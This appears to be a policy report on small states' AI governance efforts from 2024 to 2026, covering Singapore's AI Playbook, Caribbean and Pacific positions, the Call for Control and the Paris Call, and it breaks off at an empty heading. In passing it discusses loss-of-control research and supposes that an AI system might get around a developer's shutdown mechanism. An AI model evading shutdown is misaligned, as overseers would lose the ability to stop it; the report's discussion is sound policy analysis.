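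Balakrishnan called the Compact a roadmap that he hoped would close the digital divide and build capacity. Singapore followed up with more training, renewing "FOSS for Good", its aid package for FOSS members, with digital programmes to support the Compact (The Star's *UN cannot allow violations of international law to become normalised* (2024)). The package runs through financial years 2025 and 2026, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

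A month after the summit, the General Assembly's committee on economic and development questions discussed digital technology. *Statement by Mr. Han Kaijie* (Han, 2024) aligned Singapore with the statements of the Group of 77 (G77) and of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. Han, Singapore's delegate, mentioned FOSS only in connection with the Playbook, which he described as a collection of members' "stories, experiences and collective wisdom". FOSS members could learn about AI together, but they still negotiated mostly through regional groups and the G77.

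FOSS also had little formal part in the other main UN project on AI that year. In 2023 the Secretary-General had appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to propose how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists 47 consultations and other events between January and May 2024. The experts or their staff met officials from ASEAN, the Latin American and Caribbean states and the G7, and they visited China and Silicon Valley. The list includes no session with FOSS or AOSIS as a group, although many of their members belong to the regional groups on it.

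Small states did have informal access. Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy whose office supported the advisory body, was a guest at the launch of Digital FOSS in 2022. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, the body held its third and last meeting in Singapore on 28 and 29 May 2024. The Digital FOSS ministers met there the next day, and the body's list of events includes the technology conference that brought them together. People from the two meetings probably talked, but there is no public record of what small states asked for or whether it affected the report.

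The experts went further than the Playbook on fairness. They concluded that it would be deeply unfair to leave the governance of AI to a few developers or the countries that host them, because most people would have to live with the results without any say. Small states could have made this argument in 2024, and their numbers in the General Assembly would have given it some weight. Balakrishnan made a very similar argument two years later, saying that a few powerful states and big companies should not monopolise the rules for technology (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*).

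### A living document

Singapore and Rwanda called the Playbook a "living document" that they would update from time to time, and invited members to send more contributions. This made sense because AI was changing quickly and the first version had relied on few countries.

They do not appear to have published a second version of the playbook. In May 2026 the copy on IMDA's website was still dated 22 September 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued AI Playbook for Small States*, part of a database that tracks government policies, lists only the original publication in its timeline. A February 2026 report from the International Science Council (2026) also cites the 2024 edition, under its old name of "AI Governance Playbook". IMDA may have collected new examples without publishing them, but the edition available in 2026 contained nothing about the models of the previous two years.

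At the General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, a Singaporean diplomat said that Singapore was still running courses with ITU and UNDP for small states (Yong, *Statement by Ms Charine Yong*). That December, another Singaporean diplomat described Digital FOSS as a platform for exchanges on digital governance, cybersecurity and innovation (Ong, 2025, *Statement by Ms Karen Ong*).

In September 2025 Teo announced Singapore's next large project, the Singapore Digital Gateway, a website that gives foreign officials access to training and to more than 30 of the country's strategies, guides and software tools (GovInsider's *Singapore launches gateway to provide countries access to digital resources*). It is probably easier to keep up to date than the Playbook, since Singapore doesn't have to wait for others to contribute. But officials who use it will learn mainly what Singapore has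 done, and a city-state with world-class universities and dozens of data centres is not a typical small state.

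## Regional positions and the first UN dialogue on AI, 2025 to early September 2026

Singapore took up the larger risks that the AI Playbook left out, but it worked with scientists and a few governments, mostly of larger states, rather than through Digital FOSS. Meanwhile, Caribbean and Pacific organisations began to develop their own positions on AI, and two small states chaired the UN's first general meeting on how to govern it.

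### Singapore and the safety researchers

In April 2025 a large machine-learning conference brought many leading AI researchers to Singapore, and the government held a meeting on AI safety alongside it. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, academics from China and the West, and officials from government institutes that test AI models. In May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

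The researchers agreed that scientists should study better ways to measure how dangerous a model is, to build systems that behave as intended, and to monitor systems after release and intervene if something goes wrong. They also included research on how to keep control of AI that is more capable than the people overseeing it. They argued that rival companies and countries have good reason to share some safety research, because everyone would suffer from a serious accident.

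The Singapore Consensus put Chinese and American researchers behind a common agenda that included loss of control, though it placed no duty on any company or government. Singapore was well placed to host them. RSIS describes how the country avoids choosing between China and the United States. It has American investors, Huawei set up a cloud and AI lab there in 2019, and Alibaba has tried out its AI products in the country. Other hosts were possible, since Western and Chinese scientists had already met on the same subject in Britain, Beijing and Venice.

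Singapore also tests models jointly with other governments. It was the only small state among the founders of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In 2025 its institute coordinated a test of two openly available models in ten languages. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader did not always agree with the human graders. The languages included Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, but no Caribbean creole or indigenous Pacific language.

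A later exercise that year covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyber-attacks. Both exercises were mostly about how to test well, and neither gave an institute the power to block a model's release. Still, Singapore was the only small state in the network that had a part in deciding how governments test AI.

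### The Caribbean Task Force

Caribbean telecommunications ministers, working through the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, set up a one-year task force to recommend AI policies that the whole region could share. The Caribbean AI Task Force published an interim report in December 2025 and released its *Final Report* (2026) at a forum in Trinidad the following July.

The Task Force started from a weak position. By early 2026 no member of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, had adopted a standalone national AI strategy. In a 2025 ranking of 195 governments' readiness for AI, Jamaica came 93rd, and the other ranked CARICOM members came between 122nd and 189th. The Task Force also complained that Caribbean countries are often missing from international data, which it considered arguably worse than ranking badly, because a low-ranked country has at least been counted.

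The Task Force emphasises the risks of bias, exclusion and false information. Speech and language models work measurably worse on Caribbean English and creoles than on the dialects their developers designed them for. The region's newsrooms have little money to check whether videos are real, and faked videos appeared in the Irish and Dutch election campaigns in 2025. Jobs are another worry, because Jamaica has about 60,000 in call centres and similar outsourced services, where much of the work is routine enough for AI to take over.

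The Task Force made seven recommendations, set out in full in its chair's *Final report on AI harmonization* (Ramlal, 2025). Most concern domestic or regional policy, including shared data rules, training, cautious use of AI in public services and better disaster warnings. One would require AI systems to be tested across Caribbean languages and dialects before governments use them. None deals with catastrophic AI risk. The Task Force wrote that the Caribbean "does not need to compete in frontier-model development" but must decide the terms on which foreign models enter the region.

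The seventh recommendation, the most relevant to influence abroad, is that CARICOM choose a common position and representation for the UN's talks on AI, consider a regional agreement of its own, and work with the Pacific Islands Forum and other groups of small states to share the cost of developing standards. The recommendation is sensible, but the final report came out on 23 July 2026, about two weeks after the first UN dialogue ended. The next session was due in New York in 2027.

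The Task Force's 36 members came from ministries, companies, universities and international bodies, and according to Ramlal they served in their own capacity, so the report should not be read as the position of Caribbean governments. The University of the West Indies (UWI, 2026), which co-hosted the launch, reports his view that CARICOM is the only comparable regional bloc without an agreed collective instrument on AI. The report itself claims that CARICOM is the only one without a "binding" instrument, which overstates the contrast. Of the ten other groups it lists, only the European Union and the Council of Europe have binding rules. The African Union has a strategy and ASEAN has voluntary guidance.

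CARICOM's technology ministers may since have partly filled the gap. Davis reports in *CARICOM urged to accelerate digital transformation to strengthen competitiveness, resilience* that they agreed on regional frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and digital skills. The Task Force still listed no CARICOM instrument in July 2026, so perhaps the ministers approved a work plan rather than rules, or met after the Task Force had finished. There is no sign that they demanded anything of frontier developers.

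### Two small states in the chair

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue lets governments, companies and others compare experience and discuss cooperation. It does not negotiate treaties or cover military AI.

The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, both small states by population, co-chaired the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) includes interviews they gave beforehand, in which neither sounded much like an AOSIS negotiator. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said AI could be "a great equalizer" for many countries, but that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they might never catch up. He added that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries "leaves other countries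 with a lot of questions". Egriselda López of El Salvador stressed the gap between countries with strong infrastructure and research and those still struggling with basic connectivity. She valued the Dialogue as the first UN platform where all member states could discuss AI governance.

Chairing the meeting gave the two countries a say in how it ran. AOSIS gained similar influence in 1995 through its seat on the climate conference's Bureau, but that conference could adopt decisions, such as the mandate that led to the Kyoto Protocol. The Geneva meeting had no comparable decision to make. Small states got a prominent hearing there, but nothing that required a developer or its home government to act differently.

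The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. No country may have more than two members, which favours small states, since most of the world's best-known AI researchers work in a few large countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who is from the Philippines, so neither comes from a small state.

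The panel may be more useful to small states than the Dialogue because it gives them an official source on the risks. Island diplomats relied on the IPCC in much the same way. Bengio said before the meeting that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether through malicious users or on its own. A few weeks later, the Caribbean Task Force cited the panel's preliminary report, including its warning that methods for evaluating AI are not keeping up with the technology. But the Task Force used the report mainly to argue that the Caribbean needs more say over AI, and did not ask for any limit on frontier models.

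### The Pacific principles

Pacific governments went a step further than Caribbean ones because their leaders endorsed a text. East Asia Forum's *Pacific island nations must reboot regional AI leadership*, republished by the Lowy Institute, had argued that the region lacked a clear AI strategy and risked passively receiving foreign frameworks. Pacific technology ministers approved regional AI principles in July 2026, and foreign ministers backed them in August. Fiji's Ioane Naivalurua said the principles would anchor AI in "safety, cultural values, and ethical governance" suited to the islands, according to PINA's *Pacific AI principles endorsed* (2026).

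The leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum (the successor to the South Pacific Forum) then met in Koror, Palau, in the week after 29 August. They endorsed the Pacific Digital and Artificial Intelligence Technology Principles as the region's first collective position on AI. Ligaiula (2026), who reported from Koror, lists what they wanted from the technology:

- AI that is centred on people and in line with Pacific values
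- transparency, accountability, safety and "meaningful human oversight"
- protection for Pacific languages, cultures and traditional knowledge
- narrower inequalities, with more local skills and control over digital systems
- attention to the energy and environmental costs of digital infrastructure

The leaders discussed AI as Pacific people use it. They also linked technology to regional peace and security, but in terms of using it responsibly and peacefully. Safety and human oversight could in principle apply to a frontier model that its developer can no longer control, but the reported position does not connect them to that danger or to the companies that build such models.

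The principles are meant to guide a Pacific AI Governance Framework, which the leaders will consider in 2027. Before then, governments are to test and adapt the principles (PINA (2026)). The framework could therefore still address frontier risk, but someone would need to propose a specific demand. So far, the Pacific position contains no equivalent of the 20% cut or the 1.5°C limit.

The Koror meeting did little to show that the Forum could press such a demand. Devpolicy's *Affirmed, noted, endorsed* (2026), by Tess Newton Cain and Stefan Armbruster, calls the meeting's communiqué "increasingly flabby" and counts 38 uses of "reaffirmed" and 20 of "endorsed", but only one of "tasked". The leaders of Fiji, Kiribati, New Caledonia, Samoa and Vanuatu did not attend.

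The leaders' response to a Chinese missile test in July is probably a better guide to how the Forum would deal with a great power over AI. The missile crossed the maritime zones of several members and landed near the boundary between Kiribati and Tuvalu. The leaders expressed concern and asked all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of future tests, without naming China. Even so, Nauru dissociated itself from the paragraph. If the Forum could not agree on stronger language about a missile, it seems unlikely to confront China or the United States over the testing of AI models.

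The Forum is also not purely a group of small states. Its 18 members include Australia, whose government weakened the Forum's statement on climate change in 1997. Australia might be more helpful on AI because it has no comparable industry of frontier developers to defend, but the islands can't use the Forum to speak without Australia.

### AOSIS and the wider SIDS group

Neither AOSIS nor SIDS as a group appears to have adopted a common position on AI governance by early September 2026. The Caribbean Task Force's list of regional and international instruments includes entries for bodies as varied as the G7 and the Arab League, but none for AOSIS or SIDS.

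UN researchers have written about AI in small islands, but their work doesn't commit the islands' governments to anything. For example, a policy brief from the United Nations University's unit on electronic government describes AI already in use for disaster response in Fiji, energy planning in Palau and disease outbreak forecasting in Jamaica. But more than 70% of small island developing states lack good enough data for AI, and many have no public AI strategy (UNU-EGOV (2026)).

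Of the 39 members of AOSIS, 28 belong to either CARICOM or the Pacific Islands Forum. Both regions care about language, data, skills and control over imported systems, so they could probably agree fairly quickly on a joint text about them. The Task Force's proposal to work with the Pacific would be a start. But AOSIS exists mainly to negotiate on climate, and many of its members have very few diplomats. In 2026 they were also preparing for the climate conference in Antalya and dealing with the aftermath of the court opinions. These demands probably help explain why nobody had made AI a priority for the alliance.

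### Who decides in a small government

Two studies from 2026 help show how small administrations govern AI from the inside. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals*, published on 6 July, draws on workshops, meetings and visits in eleven countries and territories that had taken part in the agency's programme on AI trust and safety. The researchers wanted to know what officials were already doing, and did not rank the countries or propose a model law.

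UNDP found that many of the most important decisions about AI are made outside policy. Procurement offices make them when they choose a supplier, and civil servants make them when they start using a tool without guidance or approval. Sometimes the supplier effectively decides, because a software update can change how a system behaves after the government has bought it. UNDP concluded that rules have to apply in these everyday settings to have any effect.

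This is believable, and it suggests that a national AI strategy may matter less than the Caribbean Task Force thinks. But the eleven places that joined a UN programme may not be typical, and workshops can show that a problem exists without showing how common it is. Purchasing decisions also give a government limited control, because an official can refuse to buy a chatbot that treats people unfairly, but refusing has no effect on a dangerous model running in another country.

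Mohamed Shareef reached similar conclusions from his own career. He was the chief information officer of the Maldives' National Centre for Information Technology and later a minister of state responsible for technology. His paper, "The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox", won first prize at a 2026 ITU conference. Its argument is a conceptual framework illustrated with cases rather than a survey, and Shareef (2026) gives a short version in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*.

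According to Shareef, a government buying an AI system wants citizens to be able to understand and contest its decisions, wants to set its own policy without depending on a foreign supplier, and wants to inspect and change the system itself. He argues that it can't have all three at once. He imagines a small state asking for a biometric identity system that gives everyone easy access, can't be used for surveillance, is fully open to audit and costs less than half a million dollars. He writes that no supplier could provide it, and that the officials would know this before they asked for bids.

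The example does not quite prove the point, because its result depends largely on its price limit. Shareef himself says that large economies use money and scale to cover up their dependence. The problem may therefore be more a very tight budget than a true trilemma, although the distinction makes little practical difference to a country that can't spend more. He adds that data protection offices in these countries have one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe.

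Shareef proposes five requirements that the ITU could turn into technical standards between 2027 and 2029. Automated systems would keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and citizens could appeal an automated decision to a person with authority to overturn it. Suppliers would give advance notice of model changes that affect who qualifies for a service, and would disclose where their training data came from. Citizens' data would stay in the country, with a third party holding a copy of the model in case the supplier withdrew. Shareef says two of the five are ready to use, with free code.

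Some of these would require companies to change what they do, which makes them more specific than anything in the Pacific principles. The rule on model changes, for example, addresses the problem with updates that UNDP found. But ITU standards are generally voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a contract, and Shareef admits that small states' contracts are too small to give regulators much bargaining power. He therefore wants countries to share technical staff and bargain together through CARICOM, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission. He writes that no island nation of a few hundred thousand people "will ever audit a frontier model ...". Singapore's joint tests show that such pooling is possible, though Singapore brought its own institute, which most islands could not do.

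### Why catastrophe ranks low

A common reason the islands' leaders give for their priorities is the fear of dependence. Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, told other CARICOM leaders in February 2026 that control over algorithms, standards and networks now shapes a country's economic power, security and freedom to make policy (Our Today's *Holness calls for strategic recalibration at CARICOM's 50th Heads of Government Meeting* (2026)). Grenada's prime minister, Dickon Mitchell, worried that the region would be "left at the margins of the global digital economy". In this view, the urgent danger is that other people's AI will run a country's services on terms the country had no part in setting.

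They also expect AI to solve problems that already threaten them. Nigel Cassimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union said the region should use it to "reduce our vulnerabilities and amplify our strengths", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). Shareef describes a minister who must choose between a foreign company's cyclone-prediction model, whose workings are secret, and no early warning. Principles about transparency will have little influence on that choice. In Kiribati, satellites and AI help catch illegal fishing boats, which has recovered about US$2 million a year in fines, according to UNDP's *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future* (2026).

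Basic access is recent in some places. The Koror communiqué welcomed that every Forum member was connected to an undersea cable for the first time. A government that has only just gained a reliable connection has good reason to think first about how its people can use it.

The UNDP officials Kanni Wignaraja and Munkhtuya Altangerel point out that much Pacific knowledge about navigation, weather and land is oral and held in common, and that some of it is sacred and deliberately unwritten. Developers who train models on written text will leave this knowledge out, or may take what communities never agreed to share. Few governments outside the region are likely to raise the issue, so it probably won't be raised unless Pacific states do so.

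These leaders mostly did not discuss the possibility of an AI catastrophe, and none argued that one is unlikely or would spare small islands. One likely reason is that telecommunications officials and development agencies, whose job is to connect people and improve services, did much of the work on the documents. In the climate talks, ambassadors and heads of government made the islands' case from the start and presented it as a question of survival.

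The Task Force warned that a country absent when others write the rules still has to live with them. It applied this reasoning to data, trade and technical standards, but not to the safety of the models themselves. The reasoning would also support taking frontier risk more seriously, since the Caribbean would be exposed to the consequences of an AI developer's failure whether or not it had discussed them.

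Caribbean governments have taken a common position on a severe risk from AI. In 2023 CARICOM adopted a declaration on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to fire. The declaration called for a binding international treaty, although no Caribbean country builds such weapons.

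## Small states take up frontier AI risk, September–December 2026

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a statement on frontier AI risk, which the Caribbean and Pacific positions had left out. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a UN treaty on AI. In November, four small states signed a declaration in Paris alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

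### The Call for Control

The initiative came together quickly and informally. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Wall Street Journal that he had texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with President Macron of France on a French island off Newfoundland, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). The small-island states had built their climate bloc through a conference in the Maldives and their ambassadors at the UN. Norway and Finland relied on personal contacts between leaders, which is faster but favours leaders who already know each other.

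In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, the leaders asked for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust.
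- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Some news reports made this sound stronger. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story in The Jakarta Post, reported that the leaders urged "binding safety measures". Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026), in the Straits Times, described a call for binding international government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation.

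AFP's description of binding international oversight goes further than the text. The leaders asked UN members only to explore an institution, which does not commit governments to creating one. They did demand mandatory testing, which would be binding if a government required it, but they addressed that demand to companies and did not specify who would enforce it.

The leaders also left the capability thresholds undefined. A threshold might be a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, or to copy itself onto other computers without permission. Governments would have to agree on which abilities count, how to test for them, and what to do once a model reaches a threshold. Postponing these decisions probably made the statement much easier to sign.

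The second demand is closest to what Caribbean and Pacific governments had been asking for, because most of them have no institute that could test a frontier model. The leaders also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. That language may have helped attract Kenya and South Africa.

### Who signed

Leaders or ministers from 20 states and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. Ten of the states have fewer than 10 million people: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. Eight of those ten are in Europe, and nearly all are rich. Ten is also a small number compared with the 108 members of FOSS.

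Singapore was the only AOSIS member on the list. No Caribbean state signed, and the only signatory from the Pacific Islands Forum was Australia. Two small states led the Call for Control, but they recruited allies of all sizes, including Germany, Canada and Spain, rather than trying to organise small states as a group, as AOSIS does.

Neither the United States nor China had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and India as other major AI countries that had not. Some of these may have preferred their own plans. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. France had pressed the UN Security Council to discuss AI, which the Council did on 23 September, and France was to host its own meeting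 in November.

A G20 agreement would have the advantage of including the United States and China. Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye belong to the G20 and signed the Call for Control, so they could bring its demands there. None of the ten small signatories is a G20 member.

The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse, but it is unclear how many did. Stanciuc counted 21 countries on 22 September, when the Dutch government published the text. Another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted signatures, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone later signed the Paris declaration, which mentions the Call for Control approvingly but doesn't commit them to the three demands.

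### Singapore's idea of a convention

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had signed the Call for Control, which does not mention a treaty. His foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the possibility of one in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September.

Balakrishnan described three dangers: people losing control of autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and AI causing widespread political, social and economic disruption. The AI Playbook had covered parts of the third but not the first two.

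Balakrishnan had been blunter the day before, in a conversation with Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society in New York. He said he was not a "doomsdayer" but thought the risks were very high. He also said that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI system's kill switch, even its creator, "is fooling you", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

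Even so, he did not want AI development to stop. He told the Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that frontier AI companies stood to make. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine, and traffic lights that mean the same thing everywhere. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when the systems go wrong.

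Balakrishnan said that governments must "explore all options", including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Like the climate convention, such a convention would presumably leave detailed duties to later agreements.

Singapore floated a convention, but several headlines turned this into a firm proposal. The Straits Times and CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) both used the word "proposes". IANS reported that he had called for talks on a convention, though the words it quoted were a question, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" He was clearly sympathetic to the idea, since he mentioned the treaties on climate and the law of the sea as examples of difficult but necessary negotiations. But he offered the Assembly no draft, timetable or list of duties, all of which AOSIS had put into its early climate texts.

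Asking other governments to explore the idea before proposing it lets Singapore find out who would support it. If Singapore had submitted a draft and the United States had rejected it at once, those governments might have been reluctant to take up the subject again. Asking first also exposes Singapore to much less trouble with either superpower, and Balakrishnan told the Asia Society that his country and its neighbours need access to technology and open supply chains.

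His reasons for thinking a halt unrealistic would also make a strict treaty hard to get. A government that won't pause because it fears losing to a rival has the same reason to refuse limits on what its companies may build. The best reply is that testing a model burdens a developer far less than stopping work, so the United States and China might accept a duty to test even if they would never agree to stop. That seems plausible, at least while the tests are quick and rarely lead anyone to hold back a model.

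Treaty-making is also slow compared with AI development. Balakrishnan estimated that American companies were perhaps six months ahead of Chinese ones in frontier models. Binding emission targets took effect 13 years after the climate convention. Even if an AI convention led to binding rules in a quarter of that time, developers would release several generations of models before the rules took effect.

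### A body like the ITU or the IAEA

Balakrishnan also thought countries might need an international institution to set common technical standards for AI. His examples were the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology.

The ITU and the IAEA would be very different models for AI. The ITU helps governments and companies agree on how networks connect, and most countries cooperate because they want their phones to work abroad. The IAEA also sets safety standards, but it is best known for sending inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency with similar inspection powers would need access to data centres or the models themselves. Balakrishnan cited both bodies for their work on standards, which large states would find easiest to accept. By contrast,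 leaders had specifically mentioned verification in the Call for Control.

He insisted that every state must have a meaningful stake in whatever emerged, including states that are poor, lightly armed or without advanced models of their own. In the same speech he said that when a universal agreement is out of reach, countries can start with a smaller one, then let others join. His examples were two Asia-Pacific trade agreements (AsiaOne). The approach could also suit AI, since 20 governments had already signed a common statement that week.

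The clearest support came from Türkiye. President Erdoğan used his own address to the Assembly to call for a common international legal framework for AI, according to Garekar. He made a similar argument but did not endorse Singapore's version, so it is too early to call this a coalition. By early December, there was little sign that any government had moved to start negotiations.

### Talking to the companies

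On 15 October, Balakrishnan returned to the subject at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore. He said that Singapore, as a small state, believed any global consensus had to include small and developing countries. He added that even the superpowers would never control every layer of the technology, so some interdependence would remain.

Balakrishnan spent much of the speech on technology companies. A chief executive's decisions about who gets access to a model, when to deploy it and what safeguards to use can affect the security of countries that had no part in them. He compared the technology giants to the British and Dutch East India companies, which raised armies, negotiated treaties and governed territory, and said he hoped today's companies were not the same. Chee reports that he wanted a "new compact" between governments, technology companies and the wider international community,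 starting with a shared and honest assessment of the risks.

The comparison is rather dramatic, but the UN approach does have a gap. Companies are not UN members, so a small state that works only through the General Assembly depends on the American or Chinese government to pass its concerns on to the developers.

Balakrishnan cited a UN working group on the security of information technology, which Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025, as evidence that governments could still agree. The group included the United States, China and Russia, and it reached consensus despite their disputes. This is good evidence that a small state can lead rivals to an agreed text. However, the UN's norms for how states should behave in cyberspace are voluntary, so the consensus is much weaker evidence that states will act on what they agree.

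Singapore was also dealing with developers directly. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on evaluating AI models for safety and security, and that OpenAI backed Singapore's call for transparency about AI incidents. These arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill, but unlike anything that came out of Digital FOSS, they involve firms that build frontier models. Most small states have no testing institute to offer as a partner, so they could not easily copy these arrangements.

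### The Paris Call

Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people joined the discussion by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The discussion produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Early reports listed only six. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) includes a tenth, Sakana AI.

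Four of the nine states are small. Bahrain, Finland and Norway had already signed the Call for Control, but Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, had not. Singapore did not sign the declaration, which left it without any AOSIS members. The declaration lists several earlier efforts to build on, including the Call for Control and the Security Council meeting, but does not mention Singapore's idea of a convention.

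The signatories' three main commitments were to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, accept responsibility according to their role, and share information about serious incidents. The risks they named included loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Because companies were present, the text included some promises from developers but used softer language on testing than in September.

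| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release, with sufficient access for evaluators | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies share information and explore a mechanism for doing so |
| Shutting models down | No specific demand | Developers build in ways to shut down operations within their control |
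| Liability for damage | No specific demand | Governments recognise a need to clarify it |
| New international institution | UN members explore one | No proposal |

The shutdown promise is the most specific. It covers training and internal use as well as released products, which matters because a dangerous model could cause harm before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Its weak point is the phrase "within their control", because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded. If Balakrishnan was right about kill switches, a system may also be able to get around a shutdown mechanism that a company built in good faith.

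The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The effect of this promise varies by country, and where a government has no such standards for frontier models, a company has nothing to comply with. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could reasonably claim to keep that promise without changing anything.

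The most useful part for small states may be the plan to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and keep a public repository of testing methods. Officials in Freetown could then read what better-equipped institutes had found about a model. The signatories gave a role in this to the international network of testing institutes that Singapore helped found, so Singapore may contribute even though it did not sign.

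The Paris Call's passage on liability could matter more in the long run. In it, governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage from AI, including harm that crosses borders. Small island states fought over the same question for decades in the climate talks, and rich countries conceded very little. On AI, governments addressed the question at the start, but they accepted only that the law needs to be clearer, and one stated aim is to give AI companies legal certainty. A clear rule could make it easier for a small country to claim compensation, or it could cap what a company has to pay.

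According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was unenforceable and set no shared limits on risk. This seems right, since the signatories did not agree on a level of danger at which a developer must stop, or on a penalty for breaking a promise. Google, Meta and China did not sign. The US government did not sign either, though its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

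A defender of the Paris Call could answer that companies would not have signed a text with penalties, and that public promises at least give journalists and governments something to hold them to. The shutdown commitment might be enforceable through this kind of public pressure, because a company either has a shutdown mechanism or doesn't. The evaluation promises are so heavily qualified that it would be hard to show a company had broken them.

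Norway followed up three days later with an agreement with the United Kingdom. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, would share methods for testing advanced models and knowledge of their risks. Ministers also agreed to look for ways the two countries' initiatives on international AI rules could support each other, which might bring Norway's ideas closer to the G20.

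The statement creates no legal obligations, and much of it concerns defence, computing and industry. It should still help Norway judge frontier models itself, because Britain has one of the most experienced government testing teams. A country without Norway's money and alliances would struggle to get the same offer.

### Invitations from Beijing and Washington

While small states were deciding whether to support common rules on frontier AI, China and the United States were inviting them into rival groupings. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025 and presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. The US-led Pax Silica coalition, launched in December 2025, mainly aims to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. In the summer of 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*,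 from the American research institute Brookings, described the two countries as moving further apart on AI.

The two groupings have different purposes, so a country could in principle join both, but a government that joins one has to consider how the other superpower will react. This is especially awkward for Singapore, which signed Pax Silica's founding declaration and also hosts Chinese technology companies.

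Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament on 9 September that China had invited Singapore to take part in WAICO and that ASEAN had no common position on either grouping. Singapore would therefore consider the invitation alongside its broader dealings with China and other partners (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)).

Teo neither accepted nor refused, which is a sensible answer for a country that gains from working with both sides. Because ASEAN has no position, Singapore is free to choose, but it could not present its choice as a regional decision if one of the superpowers objected.

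Smaller and poorer countries may find it harder to wait, because a government with no computing power of its own could gain a lot from Chinese models and training, or from a place in an American supply chain. Neither grouping is mainly meant to control dangerous frontier models. But a country that relies on one superpower for its AI is likely to hesitate to criticise how that superpower's companies test their models.

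### How the superpowers responded

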